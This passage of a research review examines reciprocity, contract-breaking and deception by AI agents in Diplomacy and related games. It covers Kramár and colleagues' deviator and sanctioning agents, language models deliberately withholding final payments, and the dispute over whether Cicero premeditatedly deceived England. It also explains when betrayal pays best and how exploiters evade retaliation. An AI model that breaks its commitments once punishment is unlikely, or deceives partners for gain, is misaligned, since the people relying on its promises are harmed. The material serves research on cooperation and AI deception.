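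Theory gives a reason to expect information to matter here. Vallinder and Hughes cite a condition from earlier work on reputation: giving only to those with a good record can hold out against free riders if

q·b > c,

where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and b and c are the benefit and cost of a gift. Since gifts double in value in their game, q must be above one half. When they cut the record from three rounds to one, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents. In Diplomacy, where promises are private, a player who wants credit from third parties for a costly favour has to tell them about it.

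Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of such talk. In their donation game, which had no fixed end, agents again never met the same partner twice, and nobody else saw whether a donor gave. Without any way to share information, six of the eight models never gave. When each recipient could post a public message about its donor, the models gave in 60 to 100 per cent of rounds. The agents otherwise decided in the same way, so the difference came from the messages.

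In this game, agents alternate between giving and receiving, so a donor that gives up c now can expect b in the next round. Cooperation can last if the donor at least breaks even, which requires γb to be at least c, where γ is the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one. Zhu and colleagues found that their agents generally gave more as γ increased, and this pattern was clearest in the reasoning models. That agrees with the formula, unlike the results of Tewolde and colleagues with changing partners.

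The researchers also planted a greedy agent that never gave and never posted a message. The others gave it less and less as they encountered it and read complaints about it. This result comes closer than the others to showing cause and effect, because the researchers fixed the greedy agent's behavior in advance. The copy bot in the Gifting game, which taught its partner to give by returning every gift, is a similar case. But because the greedy agent refused every time, its treatment shows only that persistent refusal loses cooperation, not how much an agent gains by accepting one unfavorable agreement.

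### What human Diplomacy players respond to

The evidence from people playing Diplomacy is observational. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng, 2023) studied about 13,000 messages from online games. Senders marked each message as true or false when they sent it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Annotators labelled a sample of sentences for the sender's own plans, the recipient's moves, other players' moves, reasoning, and friendliness. Classifiers trained on those labels then labelled the full set.

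As a short-term outcome, Jaidka and colleagues measured whether the recipient believed a message. After adjusting for conversation length and differences between games, they found that recipients were less likely to believe messages in which senders disclosed their own plans or were friendly. They suggested, after seeing the results, that such messages are the least useful to the recipient in practice. Another possible explanation is that players become friendlier when they sense distrust or are about to attack. Recipients disbelieved only 4.3 per cent of messages, and the labels poorly predicted which ones.

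Jaidka and colleagues measured long-term success by which of the two players in a conversation finished with the higher score. A model predicted this correctly 79 per cent of the time using the players' scores so far and their positions in the network of who messaged whom, and 64 per cent of the time using network position alone. The researchers take this as a sign that social influence helps players win. But a player who is ahead is likely to finish ahead, and others have good reason to write to a player who is doing well, so success may produce the influence rather than the other way round.

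Friendliness and openness alone did not make these players more credible. The study can't show whether accepting agreements did, because its labels group proposals, counter-offers and requests for clarification together and don't record which proposals the recipient accepted. A recipient who discounts friendly words, which commit the speaker to nothing, may still respond to a favour that requires a sacrifice.

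Players read moves as signals. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player named Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for no-press Diplomacy, signaled cooperation through moves that had no tactical purpose. One player's memory of a game can't show whether such signals bring an agent more help than it would have received in the same position without them.

### Telling cause from correlation

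Even a study that recorded every acceptance could find that players who accept more agreements receive more help later, without the acceptances causing the help. Cooperative players may both accept more agreements and receive more help, and so may players whose positions make them natural allies.

Accepting an offer without immediate gain can predict later cooperation without causing it. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of neighbours, one player in each pair receives such an offer. Fifty pairs are natural allies, who accept 90 per cent of the time and later cooperate 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they accepted. The other fifty are natural rivals, for whom both rates are 10 per cent. On average, 50 pairs accept (45 allies and 5 rivals), and 41 of them (82 per cent) later cooperate. Of the 50 that refuse, only 9 (18 per cent) do.

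An agent that treated the difference as the effect of accepting would set p at 0.64. Because the break-even point in the worked example is 0.5, it would conclude that accepting is worthwhile. But accepting had no effect, so the true value of p is zero.

Randomly assigning which agents accept would remove this error. None of these studies did that for no-gain agreements in a Diplomacy-style game. The human players chose their own messages, and Vallinder and Hughes let the agents choose their own gifts. Tewolde and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues experimentally varied the rules for all players, such as whether partners changed or could share information. Their results show which rules support cooperation, but not what an individual agent gains by accepting. Negotiators like those of Kramár and colleagues can't provide the missing comparison either, because they accept only deals with an expected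 gain.

Because the agents are programs, researchers could run the same position twice, make the agent accept an offer in one run and refuse it in the other, and compare how much help the agent received over the following turns. They would have to show the partner only the acceptance or refusal, since it might not reward a concession if it was told that the researchers had imposed it.

### Partners who collect and never repay

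Even if accepting brings cooperation on average, a habit of accepting attracts players who exploit it. They can do so without breaking any agreement, by accepting every favour and offering none, or by holding out for better terms from a proposer they trust.

How much the agent loses this way depends on how quickly it learns. With the earlier numbers, an agent that does a favour gives up 1 and gets back 2 if the partner reciprocates, for a net gain of 1. If the partner doesn't, the agent loses 1. If 60 per cent of partners begin lasting cooperation after one favour and the other 40 per cent never return anything, an agent that stops after one unreturned favour gains 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 on average.

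Now suppose the agent keeps assuming p = 0.6 whatever its partner does. With d = 0.8 the game lasts five turns on average, counting the first, so a partner who never reciprocates receives five favours. The agent's average result becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. The first favour was a reasonable bet, and all the additional loss comes from failing to learn from the result.

Favours can take time to return. Austria may help Germany in the spring and expect help in the autumn, but by then a Russian attack may have forced Germany to use its army elsewhere. If Austria stops cooperating with every partner that fails once, it will lose some who would have repaid it later.

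Mukobi and colleagues showed that agents can fare badly if they never stop cooperating. Their agents, built on language models from 2023, often disarmed together and scored well in *Welfare Diplomacy* when all seven players used the same model. The researchers then added an exploiter that at first behaved like the others. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or three years had passed, it switched to a program trained to win standard Diplomacy and began taking their centres. It went back to disarming when it held more than ten centres or two years remained, to collect points for the centres it had taken.

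An exploiter profited even when it was the only one. The other agents kept disarming while a neighbour attacked them, failed to organise a joint defence, and still attributed peaceful motives to the attacker. Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The more recent models that Zhu and colleagues tested were better at cutting off a player who never gave. Most of them also did better than two planted agents that never gave, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. Both tests were easier than the one in *Welfare Diplomacy*, because the planted agents never cooperated and so had a bad record from the start. An exploiter that cooperates first has a good record until it attacks.

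Past favours do not prove good intentions. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman model a player who earns another's trust through consistent, one-sided actions, such as giving guarantees or free benefits. Their examples include a new brand trying to win customers and intelligence officers who make themselves seem harmless. An agent can limit its losses by starting with small favours and offering larger ones only after its partner has repaid the earlier ones. This protects it from a partner who never gives anything back, but not from one who repays every small favour until betrayal is worth more than the partnership.

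## How much does an agent gain by breaking agreements, and what makes it keep them?

An agent gains a lot by breaking agreements with players who always keep theirs and never retaliate. In the main study of this question in Diplomacy, Kramár and colleagues found that an agent that broke its word whenever this looked advantageous won two to three times as often as opponents that never did. Against opponents that retaliated, the best strategy they found was to keep more than 99 per cent of agreements and break the few others late in the game. An agent using this strategy won less than 2 per cent more often than the retaliators.

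The researchers started from the no-press agents of Anthony and colleagues and gave them a formal language for making deals, which turned the game into restricted press. All the agents use the same fixed policy and value networks, and differ only in whether they negotiate, whether they keep their agreements, and how they treat a player who breaks one.

### What the agents can agree on

A contract in this study is a pair of restrictions, one for each player. Let Aᵢ be the set of moves open to player i next turn, where a move is a full set of orders for its units. The contract (Rᵢ, Rⱼ) limits player i to the moves in Rᵢ, a subset of Aᵢ, and player j to those in Rⱼ, a subset of Aⱼ. A player breaks the contract by making a move outside its subset. In one example, the first player may not move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move another from Piedmont to Marseilles, while the second player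 must move a unit from Brest to Gascony. Both may order their other units freely.

The agents reach contracts through one of two protocols. In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is peace, which forbids each of them to move into a province the other occupies, to enter or stay in a supply centre the other owns, or to help anyone else do so. Each player chooses which others to propose peace to, and two players are at peace for the turn if both propose it. A player can be at peace with several neighbours at once, and must then respect all of those contracts. Peace constrains these agents, because Anthony and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning made them less likely to leave their neighbours alone than networks that only imitated people.

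In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every order that both players will give. Each player can propose one contract to each of the other six, then chooses one from all those it has sent or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so each player can have at most one deal per turn. Players therefore compete for partners, and a contract that mostly benefits its proposer is likely to lose to another player's.

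Contracts under both protocols cover only the coming turn. Germany and Austria can agree in the spring that Austria will support the German move into Silesia, but the same contract can't oblige Germany to support an attack on Warsaw in the autumn. Austria will therefore sign only if it expects to be better off right after the spring moves. The contracts can't cover favours repaid later, which most entrants in the ANAC league failed to manage.

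### Estimating what a contract is worth

An agent decides whether to propose peace by comparing its chance of winning under the contract with its no-deal value. It estimates each by averaging over many simulated turns, with moves sampled from the policy network. When it simulates a player under contract, it removes the forbidden moves from that player's policy and scales up the rest. Suppose the policy gives Germany a 50 per cent chance of attacking Bohemia, 30 per cent of holding and 20 per cent of moving towards Warsaw. Peace with Austria rules out the attack, so the other two probabilities become 60 and 40 per cent. The agent reuses the sampled moves that already respect the contract and redraws only the others, which reduces the effect of luck on the comparison. It proposes peace if its own average is higher with the contract. It does not need to check whether the other player also gains,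 because that player makes its own calculation.

Propose-Choose requires more work because an agent has to find a good plan among an enormous number of them. It samples moves for itself and a possible partner, and keeps those that score well on a weighted sum of the two players' values. It then pairs each of its own remaining moves with each of the partner's. To rank these pairs, it needs a rule for weighing its own gain against the partner's, since a plan is useless if the partner won't choose it.

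### The Nash bargaining solution

The agents use a rule from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the agreement with the largest product of the two players' gains over their no-deal values:

(vᵢ − nᵢ) × (vⱼ − nⱼ),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the players' values under the agreement and nᵢ and nⱼ are their no-deal values. The rule excludes any agreement that would leave either player worse off than no deal.

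Suppose that without a deal Austria has a 10 per cent chance of winning and Germany 14 per cent, and that they are considering three contracts:

| Contract | Austria's chance | Germany's chance | Product of gains | Product if Austria's no-deal value is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 24 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 0 × 10 = 0 |
| B | 14 | 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 5 × 3 = 15 |

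The solution is B. Contract A would bring the pair a larger total gain, 12 points to B's 10, but most of it would go to Germany. If Italy then offers Austria a different deal that would give Austria a 12 per cent chance of winning, Austria's no-deal value with Germany rises to 12, and the solution changes to C. Italy's offer gets Austria better terms from Germany, even though it doesn't change what any of the three contracts would bring.

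The Nash solution is attractive for this purpose because it never selects a contract if another would be better for both players, and it treats the players equally when their situations are the same. It also doesn't depend on the units of measurement, because doubling all of Germany's figures would double every product and leave the order unchanged. An agent can therefore bargain with a much stronger or weaker player without deciding how much a point for one is worth in points for the other.

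The agents also estimate what each player could get elsewhere. They simulate a round of bargaining in which every pair takes its highest-scoring contract. Then they raise each player's no-deal value to reflect the best deal available from someone else, and repeat. They move the values only part of the way at each step, to keep the simulated players from switching back and forth between partners. Each agent then sends every other player the contract with the highest score.

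In all these calculations, the agent assumes that a partner who signs an agreement will keep it. This means setting p to 1 in the first section's formula for when trusting is worthwhile, where p is the chance that the partner will keep the agreement.

### What talking is worth

Kramár and colleagues first made contracts binding. Their Baseline Negotiators, agents that sign and keep contracts, played alongside silent agents in games with every number of negotiators from one to six. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

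The ratio of 2.49 overstates how much an agent gains by negotiating, because negotiators also compete with one another. If six negotiators play one silent agent and every game has a single winner, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator wins 15.6 per cent of games and the silent agent wins 6.3 per cent. Seven identical players would each win 14.3 per cent, so negotiation raises each negotiator's chances by only 1.3 percentage points, while the silent agent's fall by 8.

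### What breaking a contract is worth

The researchers then made contracts non-binding, as agreements are in standard Diplomacy, and introduced agents that break them. These deviators propose and accept contracts exactly as Baseline Negotiators do, but choose their orders differently.

The Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had signed no contract, so it keeps one only when the agreed move is the one it would have chosen anyway. It also doesn't use the contract to predict its partner's moves. Even so, it won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators.

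The Conditional Deviator uses that information. It assumes that its partners will comply, then compares its best move overall with the best move its contracts allow. If it expects to do even slightly better with the first, it breaks the agreement. This is the agent that won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. A single deviator that won three times as often as each of six honest opponents would win a third of all games.

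A deviator gains information as well as freedom of action. An honest partner in a Propose-Choose contract has disclosed all its orders for the turn, which the deviator would otherwise have to guess. If Austria agrees to move its army out of Bohemia, Germany knows the province will be undefended and can order its own army in.

When the Conditional Deviator negotiates, it looks for contracts that would benefit both sides if both complied. It considers breaking them only later, when it chooses its orders. An agent that proposed contracts in order to break them, for instance by persuading a neighbour to leave a border open, could presumably gain more from opponents this trusting.

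### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of defensive agent. Both play like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, and then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game. They can always identify a breach, because contracts are in a formal language and everyone sees the orders.

The Binary Negotiator stops dealing with the deviator, neither proposing contracts to it nor accepting any from it. The Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the deviator lose. It had been choosing the moves that gave it the highest chance of winning, Vᵢ. After player j breaks a contract with it, it chooses the moves that maximise

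Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where α sets how much it cares about harming the deviator. With α = 0 it would behave as before, and as α increases it pays less and less attention to its own chances. The researchers used α = 1. If several players have broken contracts with the agent, it subtracts all their chances.

Suppose Germany has betrayed Austria, and Austria is choosing between two moves. Defending Vienna would give Austria a 20 per cent chance of winning and Germany 25 per cent, while attacking Munich would give Austria 17 per cent and Germany 18 per cent. With α = 1, defending scores 20 − 25 = −5 and attacking scores 17 − 18 = −1, so Austria attacks. This lowers its own chance of winning by 3 percentage points and Germany's by 7. Austria would attack for any α above 3/7.

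Both defences reduced the deviators' advantage. When there were few Conditional Deviators, they still beat Binary Negotiators, but by much less than they beat Baseline Negotiators. Sanctioning worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioners. The defences don't disadvantage agents playing among honest players, because honest players never trigger them.

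Only the player whose contract was broken retaliates. If Germany betrays Austria, a Sanctioning Agent playing Italy keeps dealing with Germany as before. Conditional Deviators still do badly, because they break contracts for the slightest gain and soon turn one partner after another against them. They are vulnerable to sanctions because they ignore the retaliation that will follow when they estimate what they gain by breaking a contract.

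### A deviator that waits

A more patient deviator is harder to deter, so Kramár and colleagues built one, the Learned Deviator. It keeps all its contracts until a turn when it would gain enough by breaking one and lose little from retaliation. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

It measures the gain, φ, as the difference between its expected chance of winning with its best move overall and with its best move that respects its contracts. It measures the danger of retaliation, ψ, by looking at the strongest player with whom it has a contract. Let Vᵢ be the deviator's own chance of winning after the breach and Vⱼ that partner's. Then

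ψ = min(Vⱼ, 1 − Vᵢ − Vⱼ).

The danger is low if the partner is weak, which makes Vⱼ small, or if the deviator and its partner together have nearly all the winning chances, which makes the other term small. For example, if the deviator has a 55 per cent chance and the partner 40 per cent, the other five players share the remaining 5 per cent, and ψ is 0.05.

A strong partner poses little threat of punishment in this second case because it is already doing all it can to stop the deviator. If only two players could still win, Vⱼ would equal 1 − Vᵢ. A sanctioning partner would then try to maximise Vⱼ − Vᵢ = 2Vⱼ − 1, which leads to the same moves as maximising Vⱼ, so it could punish the deviator only by playing to win, as it would anyway.

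The Learned Deviator breaks its first contract when φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many pairs of values in games against six Sanctioning Agents, with over 40,000 games for each pair, and took the pair that won most often. The results were:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
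| Average length of games with a breach (turns) | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The Learned Deviator thus kept its agreements for about four-fifths of the game even when it eventually broke one. The share of contracts honoured can make an agent seem more trustworthy than it is, because agents can sign many contracts in a game of 100 turns. An agent that signed one contract every turn and broke one every five games would also honour 99.8 per cent of them.

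The Learned Deviator's overall advantage is a fairer measure of what it gains by breaking contracts than the 53 per cent of games it wins after a breach, because it waits for favourable positions and might have won many of those games honestly. Until the first breach, it plays by the same rules as its opponents, so any difference in how often they win must come from breaking contracts. An advantage of 1.7 per cent means winning about 14.5 per cent of games instead of the 14.3 per cent expected from seven identical players. The typical sampling error in this advantage over 40,000 games is about 1.4 per cent, and picking the best of many settings tends to pick a lucky one, so the true advantage may be even smaller.

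### Honesty without goodwill

The Learned Deviator keeps its contracts because breaking them early loses games. The researchers' search found that agents with cautious thresholds won more often. The agent itself has no preference for honesty and doesn't reason about its reputation. Being trusted is useful to it as long as it needs more contracts or other players might hold a grudge, and both may matter little late in the game.

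Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. They suggest the resemblance may come from Diplomacy itself, which was designed to make betrayal profitable when the victim can't easily respond. If so, agents in a game with a different structure might break their promises at other times, or not at all.

The agents have no way of valuing goodwill. According to Anthony and colleagues, the value network's inputs are the current board, the board at the last movement phase, the orders given since then, the season, the power being played, and the number of units each power is due to add or remove. The network can therefore take into account that Germany attacked Austria last turn, but not that Germany had promised peace, and it has no information about earlier events. Two identical positions with the same recent orders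 get the same value, whether Germany has honoured forty contracts with Austria or none.

This value network assigns no benefit to accepting a contract that brings no immediate gain, even if accepting it would make the agent's partner friendlier. The partner wouldn't become friendlier in any case, because Sanctioning Agents keep a record of who has betrayed them but not of who has helped them. The study therefore provides strong evidence that punishment can make agents keep their agreements, but no evidence about whether concessions earn later cooperation.

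The defensive agents are also poor at anticipating betrayal. They trust every player completely until it breaks a contract with them, then never trust it again. They could use the same simulations to estimate how much a partner would gain by cheating, and refuse contracts that made cheating too attractive. Instead, a Sanctioning Agent will sign a contract late in the game with a player who is about to profit from breaking it, as long as that player has kept its earlier contracts with the agent.

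### Why sanctioning is not quite stable

Games with one agent of one kind against six of another test whether a newcomer could invade a population. If it could, the population is not in equilibrium. The Learned Deviator's small advantage suggests that it could invade a population of Sanctioning Agents. Kramár and colleagues conclude that such a population is close to an equilibrium but not in one.

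The population is also unstable because punishing hurts the punisher's own results. While everyone keeps their contracts, Sanctioning Agents and Baseline Negotiators play identically, so agents lose nothing by becoming less willing to punish. If enough of them did, breaking contracts would become profitable again. Agents still willing to punish would then do worse as a result, and the more players betrayed them, the worse they would do.

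Other players would get much of the benefit of punishment. In the example, Austria lowered its own chance of winning by 3 percentage points to lower Germany's by 7. Since the seven players' chances add up to 100 per cent, the other five gained 10 points between them without doing anything. Each player would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to someone else. The networks in this study stayed fixed after their initial training, so the study can't show how quickly agents that kept learning would stop punishing.

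Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that cooperation may need further support, such as playing several games against the same opponents or keeping track of reputations. Repeated games would help deter betrayals near the end of a game, when the other players have no time left to retaliate in it. Suppose a late betrayal raises a player's chance of winning the current game by 20 percentage points, but the other players then treat it as a deviator in every later game, lowering its chance of winning each one by 5 points. If each game is followed by another with probability d, the expected future loss is 5d/(1 − d) points. This exceeds 20 when d is above 0.8, so the player gains from betrayal only when d is below 0.8. If the players know which game will be their last, they can't punish a late betrayal in that game.

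A shared reputation would also let players respond when someone else is betrayed, whereas Sanctioning Agents respond only when they are betrayed themselves. The deviator would then lose more by breaking an agreement, and more players would share the work of punishing it. But the players would need a reliable way to find out who had broken a promise, and in standard Diplomacy promises are private.

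### When agents can change what they promise

The deviators could respond to punishment only by breaking fewer contracts, because the negotiation rules were fixed and they couldn't promise less. Agents that can also promise less may behave differently. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), four identical agents make agreements in pairs to limit climate damage. An agent that puts in less effort gains at the expense of the others. When the researchers imposed a high penalty for falling short of a commitment, the agents avoided ambitious commitments, and their collective reward fell. The penalised contracts in the Gifting game had a similar effect early in training, when agents stopped signing because they could not yet keep their promises.

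A high share of honoured agreements can therefore mean that agents are promising very little. This probably doesn't explain the 99.8 per cent in Diplomacy, because the Learned Deviator proposed and accepted contracts by the same rules as honest agents. But in studies where agents choose what to promise, the share of promises kept is hard to interpret without knowing how much the promises were worth.

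### Language models and the last payment

Language models also tend to break contracts when little punishment remains. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as customers and suppliers in a catering business. Each contract runs for 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks, and no software enforces it. The researchers told the models to maximise their own utility, which for a supplier means profit. To study how models keep contracts separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner. The partner complied until the model broke the contract, then stopped trading, much as a Binary Negotiator does.

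The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods. It ended with a utility of 366, compared with 344 for a program that complied as long as its partner did. A supplier can't retaliate by stopping deliveries once it has made them all, so the last payment is like the last turns of a Diplomacy game. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played the supplier, it broke the contract in 42 per cent of games. In one example, it delivered as agreed but stopped once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients.

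Varying prices and spoiling ingredients made many contracts hard to fulfil, but the models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. An analysis of the models' reasoning, assisted by a language model, classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches and 56 per cent of suppliers' as deliberate.

In a further test, Sajja and colleagues told the models either not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again. Breaches fell to between 3 and 13 per cent of games. The models' utility also fell, to around the level of the compliant program for customers and well below it for suppliers. Mentioning future dealings reduced breaches even though nothing else about the game had changed, which fits the idea that agents are more honest when they expect to deal with each other again. However, the experiment can't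 rule out that the models took the statement as a hint that they were supposed to cooperate.

### Who pays for punishment?

Kramár and colleagues designed their Sanctioning Agents to punish. Language models have to decide whether to pay for punishment and whom to punish, and the results have been mixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared models with people in a public goods game where players could see one another's contributions and then pay to fine each other. In earlier human experiments, this option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but among the language models it lowered them slightly. The models tended to fine the players who had contributed more, so the fines gave nobody a reason to contribute.

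Models that reason at length seem especially inclined to free-ride. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites public goods experiments from 2025 by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which players could give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Ordinary models contributed 69 to 94 per cent, while reasoning models contributed 27 to 63 per cent and explicitly favoured free-riding in their reasoning. Such reasoning could undermine a population of Sanctioning Agents.

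Some researchers have had more success with preventing breaches than with punishing them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) found this in its own simulated society. It also cites a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court. Standard Diplomacy has no mediator, but players can prevent some betrayals by refusing agreements that leave them exposed. Austria might still support the German move into Silesia, for example, but keep an army next to Vienna.

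## How did Cicero win the trust of human players, and did it deceive them?

Meta released Cicero in 2022 to play press Diplomacy with people. It won their cooperation mainly by proposing moves that suited both sides and by usually making the moves it had announced. It also dropped promises without warning and made false statements to players. Its makers and critics disagree about whether it ever promised something it wasn't planning to do. The published messages don't show what Cicero was planning when it sent them, so they can't resolve the disagreement.

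Cicero had to negotiate in English with people, who could lie to it, ignore it or ask it to explain itself, whereas Kramár and colleagues' negotiators exchanged formal contracts with other programs. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero's two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages about them.

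### Planning around human habits

An agent that trains only against copies of itself can pick up habits that no human partner understands. This does little harm in a two-player zero-sum game, where a strategy that holds up against the best opponent also holds up against a person. In Diplomacy the agent needs allies, and people won't work with a player whose moves make no sense to them. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this happen even in Diplomacy without conversation, where a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several people.

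Cicero's planner therefore starts from an imitation policy τᵢ, which predicts player i's moves from the board and the conversation. It learned these predictions from records of online games. The planner then assumes that each player chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies and uᵢ is player i's expected score. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over the moves a that πᵢ would choose. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and grows as πᵢ favours moves that a human would seldom make. The number λ sets the price of departing from human habits.

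Suppose Cicero is playing Austria, and Germany has promised to support its attack on Warsaw. The imitation policy gives an 80 per cent chance that Germany keeps its word and a 20 per cent chance that it takes Bohemia instead. Germany's expected share of the points is 0.20 if it keeps its word and 0.25 if it takes Bohemia. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the formula gives each move a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) · e^(uᵢ(a)/λ). With λ at 0.3, the predicted chance of betrayal is 23 per cent, close to the imitation policy's 20 per cent. It rises to 57 per cent with λ at 0.03 and 97 per cent with λ at 0.01.

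Cicero has no direct measure of how far a particular person follows habit or self-interest, so it uses six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, adjusted for how uncertain the position is. It then estimates p, the chance that a partner will keep an agreement, based on what the partner has said and what the partner would gain by breaking it. The negotiators of Kramár and colleagues treated p as 1.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe three versions of a position in which Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. In the first, England accepts and promises to withdraw. Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that it will, and begins moving its own forces away. In the second, England replies that it can't trust Cicero, which then predicts about a 90 per cent chance of an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. In the third, England offers to leave the English Channel if Cicero moves its armies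 out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back its fleet but leaves the armies in place, since moving them would expose it too much.

Cicero chooses its own move by maximising u(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ set at only 0.003, so it only weakly prefers the move that people would expect after such a conversation. If Cicero were Germany in the Warsaw example, this preference would add 0.003 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.004, in favour of keeping its word. It would therefore take Bohemia for any gain of more than about 0.4 percentage points in its expected score, and here the gain is 5 points.

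### Tying messages to moves

The researchers trained Cicero's language model on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. Without further control, it would have imitated human players, including their bluffs and mistakes. The researchers controlled it by giving it an "intent" for each message, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the recipient.

To train the model to follow intents, the researchers needed human messages labelled with the moves those messages were about. They couldn't rely on the moves players actually made, because some players had lied. To find the turns that looked most deceptive, they scored each turn by how likely the player was to receive a message such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one. They discarded the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores, then trained a second model to infer the moves from the conversation (Brown, Dinan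 and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

During play, the intent contained the move Cicero planned to make and a move for the recipient. Cicero chose the recipient's move from those that the person seemed likely to make and that a human might plausibly propose, picking the one that was best for Cicero. Because the planner also gave weight to moves that benefited the recipient, many proposals suited both sides. Two Diplomacy experts on the team judged 93 per cent of a sample of messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the board.

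The planner chose moves only for the current turn. The intent's later moves came from a model that imitated human players. If Cicero, playing Germany, promised Austria in the spring that it would support an attack on Warsaw in the autumn, the planner had not yet chosen an autumn move, so the promise reflected what a person in that position might say they would do. Cicero's messages were therefore least tied to its planning when a partner had to help first and wait for the favour to be returned.

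Several filters then checked each message. Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense, and another filter blocked messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely, as a false statement about its plans would. In a test set of 1,013 messages from an early version, experts had found 20 that contradicted the plan, and the filter caught 13 of them.

A third filter estimated how recipients would respond to each message and removed any that would lower Cicero's expected score. It was meant to stop Cicero from giving away its plans, for example by telling a neighbour about an attack. The filter didn't require Cicero to say anything false, but it kept some players from learning that Cicero had turned against them.

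### Forty games against people

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022, in which players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games ended after the game year 1908, and players shared the points in proportion to the square of their supply centre counts. Over 40 games, Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

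The other players did not know they were facing a program. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not identify Cicero until after the study. Brown and colleagues explain that people might otherwise have tried to find the program and treat it differently. Some had done so in earlier no-press games, where they wanted to attack it. One player voiced suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a post-game chat, but no message sent during play showed that anyone had noticed. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short turns helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

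Cicero also sent many messages, 5,277 in total or about 130 per game, and tried to write to every player on each turn of the first two years. The researchers had noticed that the top 5 per cent of human players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player.

These results show that people worked with Cicero well enough for it to score highly. They don't measure how much people trusted it, or how many of its points came from their help.

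### Was trust one of its goals?

According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero considered conversation only for its bearing on the moves players would make that turn. It did not consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. Its objective was its expected score, with a small adjustment for human-like play, and included no term for being trusted.

The function that estimated the score could not account for broken promises either. According to Brown and colleagues, its inputs included the board and recent moves but no messages, because simulating conversations during training would have required too much computation. The value network that Kramár and colleagues used had the same limitation.

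Trust affected Cicero's predictions because the imitation policy took earlier messages as input. If Austria had complained of a betrayal, Cicero could predict that Austria was less likely to help this turn. Cicero could respond to distrust once it appeared in the conversation, but it didn't consider the future loss of trust when deciding whether to break a promise.

This may be why the team settled on honest messages. In a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Adam Lerer, one of Cicero's developers, wrote that they abandoned deception because Cicero was poor at judging how much a lie would hurt later cooperation. The Learned Deviator of Kramár and colleagues could time its first betrayal because its creators had tuned it against opponents that retaliated. Cicero had no comparable way to decide when a lie would help more than it hurt, so a general rule against lying was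 safer.

The rule applied to messages, which had to match the current plan. It did very little to make later plans match earlier messages.

### Lying and changing plans

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) examined the transcripts and disagreed. They argue that to make an honest commitment, a speaker must mean it when making it and then keep it. They found cases where they believe Cicero failed to meet each requirement.

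Park and colleagues' main example of a promise Cicero never meant to keep comes from a game in which it played France. Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it approached England only after making the plan with Germany.

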